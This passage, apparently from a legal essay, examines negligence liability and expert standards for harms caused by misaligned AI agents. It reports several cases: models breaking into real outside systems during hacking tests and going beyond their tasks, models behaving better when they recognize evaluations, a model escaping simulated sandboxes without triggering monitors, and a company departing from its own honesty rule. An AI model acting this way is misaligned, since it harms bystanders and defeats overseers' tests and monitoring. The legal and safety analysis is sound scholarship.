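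The number of practitioners is also misleading. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of between 22,000 highly trained AI specialists and 300,000 researchers and practitioners, but only a handful of organizations have had the computing power to build the most advanced models. Suppose five companies train frontier models and one of them, with 500 alignment researchers, uses a method that the others reject. All 500 may defend the method in court, but the court would be looking at one company's decision, whereas 500 surgeons at different hospitals might have chosen a method independently. With so few companies, a defendant also helps create the custom by which the court would judge it.

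The most important difference between doctors and AI developers is who bears the risk. The respectable minority rule lets a doctor use a treatment that most colleagues reject, but the law of informed consent gives the patient a chance to refuse it. Haskell Karp, for example, signed a consent form that described the mechanical heart. A third party whose data a misaligned agent destroys has not agreed to the risk and may never have heard of the developer. The developer's customer may have accepted the risk in the terms of service, but it cannot do so for anyone else.

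The professional standard also covers doctors treating unconscious patients, so it doesn't rest on consent alone. Those patients bear the risk of the doctor's judgment, but the treatment is for their benefit. Most bystanders gain nothing from an AI agent working for somebody else. Deferring to the developer would make them bear the harm from experiments that benefit the developer and its customers.

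Buildings are a partial counterexample, because courts deferred to architects and engineers for a time even though buildings can fall on anyone. Even then, the deference had limits. In a 1966 Illinois case, a pylon built with lightweight concrete instead of heavy concrete toppled in a high wind and struck a passerby. The court upheld the jury's verdict against the builders without requiring testimony from an architect or engineer. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) favors malpractice-like standards for software, but would let people recover under them only if they had a contract with the developer or something close to one. That proposal concerns financial losses, but it reflects the same idea that professional duties arise from a relationship between a practitioner and a client.

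Users resemble patients more than bystanders do, because they choose to give an agent access to their files. But few know how the developer aligned the agent. A developer that wants to rely on a user's consent should have to disclose what a doctor would, including the fact that most experts prefer another method.

### The researcher and the company

A malpractice claim normally targets an individual, and Choi's proposal for software would let victims sue the developer who wrote the code. Each AI professional would then need malpractice insurance, but Choi noted in 2024 that no such insurance existed yet. In practice, someone harmed by a frontier model will sue the company, which has the money and is responsible for its employees' negligence at work.

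If courts judged researchers by a professional standard, a company should be able to use that standard to defend only the researchers' technical choices. Executives decide when to release a model, how much computing power to spend on testing, and whether to go ahead when the safety staff object. Jurors can understand a missed warning or a rushed deadline, and the reasons for deferring to expert judgment do not apply to these decisions. No programming custom could excuse the failure of Boeing's managers to tell regulators or pilots about the software's expanded role.

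Choi worries that a separate claim against the company would indirectly let juries second-guess its engineers. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court refused to let patients add a second kind of claim against a health maintenance organization when its financial and medical decisions were mixed together. Choi would likewise protect an engineer's judgment about which tools to use or which tests to run. That protection is reasonable when the engineer made the choice. When an executive cut the testing short, the company should have to justify that decision under ordinary reasonable care. Crootof suggests a similar division, noting that courts need not apply one standard to everything a developer does. Even in health care, courts apply ordinary care to a pharmacist who accidentally gives out the wrong drug.

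### England

English law depends less on whether the defendant counts as a professional. The judge's instruction in *Bolam* referred to people who exercise a special skill, as alignment researchers plainly do, and English courts have since applied the test well outside medicine. The fear that lay jurors will second-guess experts, which is central to Choi's argument, also has little force where judges decide cases without juries.

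In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. In *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons expects the statement to influence courts, though it does not bind them. The taskforce considered it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It was much more reluctant to hold developers liable for misuse by others, especially where the AI is general-purpose.

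For autonomous harm, the taskforce's approach involves the standard of care as well as foreseeability, although the passage on such harm could suggest, if read alone, that only foreseeability matters. The taskforce added that much would depend on the system's capabilities and on how much supervision somebody "should have" exercised. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects the standard of care to vary with the facts along the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the professional who uses it. It expects contracts to allocate most of the liability. Where they do not, as with an injured bystander, it expects negligence to apply.

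The taskforce's position on professionals who use AI is clearer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies to doctors who use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that a professional may even be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

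An English judge who extended *Bolam* to alignment would ask whether a responsible body of people skilled in alignment would have accepted the developer's method, and whether their reasons withstood logical analysis. The developer could rely on this test without having a license or a code of ethics. The bystander's lawyer could reply that doctors already lose the protection of *Bolam* under *Montgomery* when they fail to tell patients about material risks, and that a developer who has told a bystander nothing should not be in a better position. The analogy is imperfect because *Montgomery* protects a patient's right to choose a treatment, and the bystander has no such choice to make.

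## Judging a choice of alignment method when experts disagree

Under both the ordinary negligence test and the respectable minority rule, a court has to learn from experts which precautions were available and which methods competent people accept. For alignment, the evidence on both points comes mostly from surveys, official reports and what developers publish about their own models.

### Where experts agree and where they divide

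Almost no one in the field claims to know how to align a model reliably. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, that alignment is not solved and that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. Anthropic called the subject "unsettled science" in a September 2026 assessment of its own models' misconduct. After such statements, a developer could hardly persuade a jury that an alignment failure was unforeseeable.

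Experts also largely agree that models are getting better at recognizing tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* credits OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation company Apollo Research with showing that frontier models can reliably tell tests from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that because of this, developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

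Experts disagree about how likely a serious failure is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like its own survival. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and a court should not assume that every distinguished AI researcher is an expert on alignment.

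People who have studied the question closely are also divided. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that known misalignment in its models will cause little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from Anthropic's newest model is low, but describes the company's risk classifications as "a function of vibes". Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with today's understanding.

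In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described best practice as something developers and governments still had to establish. A court will not find one body of accepted alignment practice, but it may find that experts agree on particular precautions. Choi suggested that courts should eventually apply a reasonable care standard where experts agree and defer to the field where they do not. Two choices developers faced in 2026 show the difference between these cases.

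### Keeping dangerous tests off the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company added a fourth incident in September. In each test, the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that its public models carry so it could measure what the models could do without them.

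Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic was using. Neither company noticed until Anthropic searched about 141,000 old test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

A plaintiff would have a strong case on breach under the ordinary test. Anthropic itself listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It could have checked every route to the internet before testing began, watched the logs in real time, and told the models which systems were off limits. These measures are a small burden compared with the damage that a skilled hacking program could do to strangers. According to Anthropic, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have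 had time to stop it. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that the cybersecurity fundamentals of the past three decades still decide such cases.

Factual cause would be easy to prove too, because Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The company could still argue that it reasonably relied on a specialist partner, or that stolen credentials and altered data are not a kind of damage that negligence law covers. On the first argument, a jury might divide the fault between the company and its partner. Neither argument depends on a disagreement about alignment.

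Experts disagree about why the models behaved as they did. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The plaintiff would not have to settle this question, because a sealed environment protects outsiders regardless of why a model acts as it does.

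The respectable minority rule would not help Anthropic, because the company never chose to connect these tests to the internet. It made a mistake in carrying out its chosen method, which the rule does not excuse.

A tester who had deliberately connected the models to the internet would have had a better defense, at least for a while. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking tests, as was its standard practice at the time, to give the models the tools a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations.

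AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests, and it tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

Suppose a developer had deliberately allowed internet access during a test in June 2026 and injured someone. Under *Bolam*, it could have pointed out that a respected government institute did the same and had a reason for it. The plaintiff could have replied, under *Bolitho*, that wanting a realistic test does not justify leaving strangers unprotected. By November the developer would have struggled to find a responsible body that still accepted the practice without strict controls. Opinion can change so quickly that a court may have to establish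 what experts accepted in a particular month.

### Relying on tests that a model may recognize

Before releasing a model, a developer puts it in staged situations to see whether it misbehaves. These tests are less informative if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests could appear harmless until its release.

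When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of the runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work of Taylor and colleagues. That figure may include runs in which the model considered the possibility and rejected it, or decided it was in a test and behaved exactly as it would have anyway.

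A lower figure from Anthropic's own tests may be more worrying. Anthropic used a judge model to score signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2, and in 43 percent of audit transcripts the judge linked those signs to a concrete choice Mythos had made. The company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

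*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure such an effect. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. On one task, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

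Experts also disagree about what better test results mean. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs of one scenario, while two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. After a similar exercise on AISI's incident, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

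Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model claims to believe that everything is simulated. A developer that dismissed a bad result because "the model knew it was a test" would therefore be in a weak position. Relying on a good result would be easier to defend, though the developer's experts would have to explain why the model would behave equally well in real use.

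A plaintiff would have to name something that the developer should have done differently. The plaintiff could point to what Apollo Research calls white-box steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity during a test, for example to suppress its awareness of being tested. If the model then behaves worse, the ordinary results were too optimistic. The plaintiff might also argue for a later or narrower release.

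The developer could answer that it never relied on tests alone, because monitors watch the model in use. The plaintiff could reply by citing AISI's tests, in which models were asked to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide.

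A jury applying the ordinary test could reasonably decide this dispute either way, but the developer would probably win under the respectable minority rule. Running staged tests and relying partly on the results is mainstream practice. AISI does it too, although it advises caution in interpreting one set of its results because of test awareness and limited coverage. The experts who would have refused to release the model may be the minority.

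Under *Bolitho*, an English judge can distinguish between developers that used the same tests. If an expert defends a release because the model passed, without considering whether the model recognized the tests, the expert has ignored the most obvious objection, and the opinion does not withstand logical analysis, however many colleagues share it. An expert who can show how the model behaved when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested has answered that objection, even if other experts are unconvinced.

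### The break-even probability

Suppose a misaligned agent could cause a loss of $1 billion, and a precaution costing $5 million would remove the risk entirely. Under the Hand formula, the developer should take the precaution if the probability of the loss is greater than

$5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

If the probability is 0.1 percent, as the developer's expert estimates, the expected loss is $1 million and the precaution is a waste of money. If it is 2 percent, as the plaintiff's expert estimates, the expected loss is $20 million and omitting the precaution is careless. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two estimates is modest compared with the range of opinion in the surveys.

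Both experts could reach their positions from the same tests. Suppose the developer tested the model in one dangerous situation 1,000 times, and it behaved well every time. Suppose also that the model will face that situation once in real use, where a failure would cause the $1 billion loss. If the tests were independent, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is under the break-even point.

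But in 960 of the 1,000 runs, the model considered whether it was being tested. The plaintiff's expert says only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it isn't thinking about tests. With no failures in those 40 runs, the same method can rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent. The risk might still be tiny, but the tests no longer show that it is below 0.5 percent. Experts disagree about whether the 960 runs should count.

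The developer's own documents may not contain an estimate to compare with the experts' figures. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or set out a process for estimating probabilities. The law may make such estimates rarer. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If a developer had written down a 2 percent estimate and skipped the precaution, that estimate would be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

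Even jurors who agree on how far to trust each expert could reach opposite verdicts. Suppose they think there is a 70 percent chance that the developer's expert is right and a 30 percent chance that the plaintiff's is. If they simply adopt the more credible opinion, the probability is 0.1 percent and the developer wins. If they ask what a careful developer would have done knowing both opinions, they should combine them:

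0.7 × 0.1 percent + 0.3 × 2 percent = 0.67 percent.

The combined figure is above the break-even point, so the developer loses. This figure fits the Hand formula better because P is the probability of harm that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, and a reasonable person does not ignore a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a $1 billion loss. The plaintiff must prove the facts on which P depends, such as the test results and what the developer knew, but not that the more pessimistic expert is probably right.

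However, combining opinions gives great influence to whichever expert testifies to the highest probability. If the plaintiff's expert put the probability at 60 percent, and the jurors gave that estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, the combined figure would still be about 0.7 percent, and nearly any precaution would then be required. A court that lets jurors weigh opinions this way has to be careful about which opinions they hear.

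### Which experts a jury may hear

American federal judges screen expert testimony before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to make sure scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone can test or has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court made none of these a requirement.

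*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this screening to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tire analyst had concluded, mainly from looking at and feeling a failed tire, that a defect caused a fatal crash. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to exclude his opinion. It held that an expert must be as rigorous in court as experts in the same field are in their ordinary work. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements. Since December 2023, it has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets them.

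The committee that drafted the 2000 version of Rule 702 explained that a judge may admit experts from the same field who use competing methods. But some states, including New York and Pennsylvania, apply an older test to novel scientific methods, which asks whether the relevant field generally accepts them. That test is harder to satisfy in alignment because few methods have existed long enough to gain general acceptance.

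An expert's opinion that the chance of a $1 billion accident was 2 percent would be vulnerable under *Daubert*. There is no record of such accidents to check the estimate against, so it has no known error rate. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. The same objection applies to the developer's expert, whose estimate of 0.1 percent has no better basis, so a judge who excluded only one of the two estimates would be deciding the case.

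Screening will tend to favor testimony that a particular safeguard was missing over testimony that a model was generally too dangerous. After its incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but another set, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because that reasoning led them to treat nothing as real. Testimony based on such a test would be easier to defend because an opposing expert could repeat the test and challenge the result.

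Some alignment research, including much of the evidence about test awareness, appears on company web pages and online forums, where nobody reviews it before it is posted. *Daubert* does not require peer review, and a simple experiment that others can repeat may be more reliable than a published estimate that they cannot. But an expert who relied on a tentative result from two days' work would still have to explain why a court should give it weight when its author was unsure of it.

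Excluding experts hurts plaintiffs more than developers, because plaintiffs have the burden of proof. A plaintiff without an expert on a technical question will usually lose before trial. English courts rely less on exclusion. Their procedural rules require experts to put their duty to the court ahead of any duty to the party paying them. Where opinion varies, an expert's report must summarize the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own position. A similar rule would help in alignment cases by stopping an expert from presenting one camp's view as the view of the field.

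### Who counts as a school of thought

The respectable minority rule requires a court to identify the people who support a method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but also the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean company Naver, so even this short list extends beyond the companies that train the most capable models.

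Suppose two of the twelve companies release models without checking how the models' awareness of being tested affected the results, and the other ten always check. Two out of twelve is 17 percent. If 17 percent of surgeons used a method, a Pennsylvania court might well call them a considerable number. But here the figure reflects only two companies' decisions, however many researchers they employ.

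Individual researchers may also hold different views from their employers. In an informal 2026 post, Taylor, an AISI researcher, described today's oversight of AI as "pretty decent" but warned that oversight may become much harder, adding that this was only a personal opinion. Some experts consulted for the work the post introduced preferred not to be named. A court cannot count supporters who are unnamed, and it would have the same difficulty with critics who write under pseudonyms.

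A sensible court would ask whether the method had support from people with no stake in the release, such as academics, government testers and independent evaluators. This would only partly solve the problem. Apollo Research says that without deeper access to models, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. If a developer shows outsiders only its test results, their approval is weak evidence for the method.

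The court could also require written support from before the accident, as Justice Nigro wanted in the neck tumor case. Surgeons may never write about a rare operation, but alignment researchers publish constantly, often within days of a model's release. If no one outside the company had defended a method in writing before it failed, a judge would have good reason to doubt that a school of thought existed.

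### When no known method would have prevented the harm

If the experts agree that no method known at the time would have made the model safe, a claim that the developer chose the wrong method fails on factual cause, because a different choice would not have prevented the injury. Causation can also be hard to prove. Anthropic searched its own training data to learn why Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, and it found no definitive root cause. An outsider with less access would be unlikely to do better.

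A claim can fail for lack of causation even when a better method existed. In the simulated scenario, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 80 percent of runs and newer models did so in 30 percent. Suppose the newer training had been available in time, accounts for the whole improvement, and would never have caused harm in an otherwise safe run. It would have prevented the harm in 50 of every 80 harmful runs, or 62.5 percent, so the plaintiff could show that it would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

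Now suppose that 15 points of the improvement came from the newer models recognizing the simulation. The training would then have prevented only 35 of every 80 harmful runs, or about 44 percent. The plaintiff would lose on causation, even though the precaution would have been well worth taking. How a court resolves the dispute about test awareness can therefore determine causation as well as breach.

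A plaintiff in this position can shift the claim from the method to the decision to train the model, use it inside the company or release it. Factual cause is then simple to show, because a model that the company never released could not have wiped the plaintiff's data. The developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that a competitor would soon have released an equally dangerous model, because the legal test is what caused this injury, and a different model might never have affected this plaintiff.

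The difficult element is then breach. The burden of not releasing a model includes everything that the developer and its customers would have gained from it. Suppose the model creates a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss, an expected loss of $10 million. If withholding it for six months would cost $300 million in lost benefits, the Hand formula does not require the delay. But suppose the developer could have required a person's approval before the model acted on outside systems. If this cost $6 million and cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, it would have saved $8 million in expected losses, and leaving it out was careless. Plaintiffs will usually do better by challenging the terms on which a model was released than by arguing that it should not have been released at all.

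Courts have less experience with the broader claim. Negligence cases normally concern how carefully someone did something, and the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that courts rarely ask whether the defendant should have been doing it at all. For example, they consider whether a driver was speeding but rarely whether the trip was worth taking. Judges do, however, examine decisions to go ahead despite a known danger. A release is also a single decision, made on a particular date by an identifiable group of people. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an AI system's autonomy obscures the human choices behind its actions, but a claim about the release focuses the case on one of those choices.

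Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the injury must still result from the risk that made the release careless. For example, if releasing a model was careless only because it might help someone make a weapon, that carelessness would not make the developer liable if the model wiped a stranger's files. The plaintiff would have to show that the danger of destructive actions was itself a reason not to release the model.

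If no alignment method works and the release still passes the Hand formula, the developer has not been negligent and the victim bears the loss. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. The case for strict liability is strongest in this situation when the victims had no say in the release and gained nothing from it.

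### Hindsight

Jurors must decide what was reasonable before the accident, but they know that it happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who had to decide in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. A majority of those who learned that the flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking it. The researchers' attempt to counteract this bias made no significant difference.

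In the $1 billion example, this kind of error would change the verdict if hearing about the accident raised a juror's estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. The evidence would make this error more likely. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. A jury would spend days on the transcripts of those six, in which the warning signs look obvious. They were less obvious to Anthropic, which at first thought it was arguably reasonable for its models to have believed they were in a simulation, and took about two months to reach a harsher conclusion.

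Fathom, an AI governance group, argues that lay juries are a poor source of standards for AI because trials come long after accidents. By the time of a verdict, it says, the field will have changed so much that companies may not be able to use the verdict to decide what care to take next. This is a fair criticism of verdicts on disputed testing methods, because those methods may be obsolete within a year. It applies less to a verdict on whether a company should have disconnected a dangerous test from the internet, because that precaution will still matter after the models change.

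Having a judge decide, as in England, would not remove hindsight bias. In a 2001 study by Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, American federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended were more likely to say they would have predicted that outcome.

Rachlinski has argued that some legal rules already partly correct for hindsight bias. One bars the use of a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence. Another is the use of custom, since a trade settled its usual practice before anyone knew about the accident. The respectable minority rule can help for the same reason, but only if the court looks at what experts had accepted before the model failed. An expert who first endorses the method at trial already knows about the failure and is being paid by one side.

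## Whether published safety frameworks show an industry custom

To find out what frontier developers accepted before a model failed, a court can start with their safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify, test for and reduce severe risks. Most of the leading companies have published one, and the documents are dated. A plaintiff might cite them to prove that the defendant skipped a precaution its competitors take, or a defendant to prove that it did what everyone else does. Either argument works only if the frameworks reflect a custom, and they agree much less on alignment than their similar layouts suggest.

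### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

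At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Naver, Cohere, G42 and Magic. By then, California and the European Union had adopted rules that refer to such frameworks.

A custom has to exist in the defendant's own line of business, so if the defendant trains the most capable models, a court would probably give the most weight to the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

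### How a framework works

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The company picks a danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers the danger serious. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company then tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards chosen for that level, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

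If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not release the model, and under some frameworks it also stops development. OpenAI sets a second threshold for development, called "Critical". A model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

This approach suits misuse, because a model that cannot help with a weapon poses no danger of that kind. It suits misalignment less well, because misalignment depends on a model's tendencies, which are hard to measure if the model can tell it is being tested. A company could set its threshold at the ability to cause serious harm, but many useful agents may already have that ability.

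### Five companies on misalignment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act on its own and deceive well enough to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that AI companies use internally, since they could tamper with the training of their successors.

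Anthropic thinks a developer with such a model should make "a strong argument" that this sabotage will not happen. The argument could rest on restrictions and code review, on monitoring, on tests showing that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, or on evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people. But this is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic itself plans to publish a report every three to six months on its models' behavior, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation on misalignment but gives no guarantee, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

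METR compared the other four companies' frameworks in December 2025. Google DeepMind had separate sets of capability levels for misalignment, misuse and automated research. xAI treated loss of control as one of two main categories of risk and described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an unusually definite xAI rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

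OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It had no separate category for misalignment, though a high rating in cybersecurity could call for safeguards against it. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so someone injured by a misaligned Meta agent would find nothing in it about misalignment. OpenAI's framework may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it.

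Of the twelve companies, METR listed only Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver as covering misalignment or loss of control by name. Anthropic's new threshold brings the total to four. Several others covered related abilities, such as a model automating AI research or copying itself to other servers.

### What the twelve frameworks share

METR identified nine common elements and recorded which companies had each.

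| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

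Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. xAI lacked three: conditions for halting development, a testing schedule and tests of full ability. These counts show whether a company wrote something under each heading, not how much it promised. METR also warns that some of the policies differ substantially.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gives a quotation and the reasoning for every rating so that others can check it.

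The scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and companies typically described open research directions instead.

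The scores need some caution. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote this study, also developed its scoring criteria with others in earlier work. Scoring involves judgment, and the researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A low score also does not rule out a custom, because an industry can have a definite custom of doing very little. The individual ratings are more useful to a court than the totals. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, so a plaintiff could not argue that a developer without one had departed from custom.

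The 54 percent figure reflects the strongest promise any company has made on each criterion, so it cannot show what is customary. It does help show what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical.

### Whether the shared practice is definite

In the shower door case, Fuchsberg required a custom to be fairly well defined. The landlords' custom met that requirement because anyone could find out whether a new door was made of safety glass. Amazon commits to applying "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one of its thresholds. A witness would have to decide what was appropriate before saying whether Amazon had done this, and that is the question the jury needs help with. Most of the frameworks have this problem. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate"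 attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make those decisions.

The thresholds for misuse are more definite, and they resemble one another. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Microsoft asks much the same about people with moderate skill. A jury could reasonably see a shared practice in these thresholds. On misalignment, the companies measure different things. xAI's rule concerns how often a model lies on a particular test, while Anthropic's threshold depends on a model's access and its capacity for sabotage.

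People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the company that wrote a threshold has trouble applying it, a court will struggle to hold the company's competitors to it.

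Whether the frameworks show a custom depends largely on how broadly a court describes the practice, as with the radios on tugs. The frameworks are good evidence of a custom of testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But a plaintiff could not cite any of METR's common elements to show a custom of checking whether a model's awareness of being tested affected the results. An alignment case will usually concern a practice closer to the second one.

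### Whether companies do what they wrote

A custom is what companies usually do, while a framework states only what they intend to do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may not reflect actual practice. Gallagher describes several departures from the frameworks in a piece for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

In August 2025 xAI published a rule limiting its models to a dishonesty rate of 50 percent on an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

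In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.

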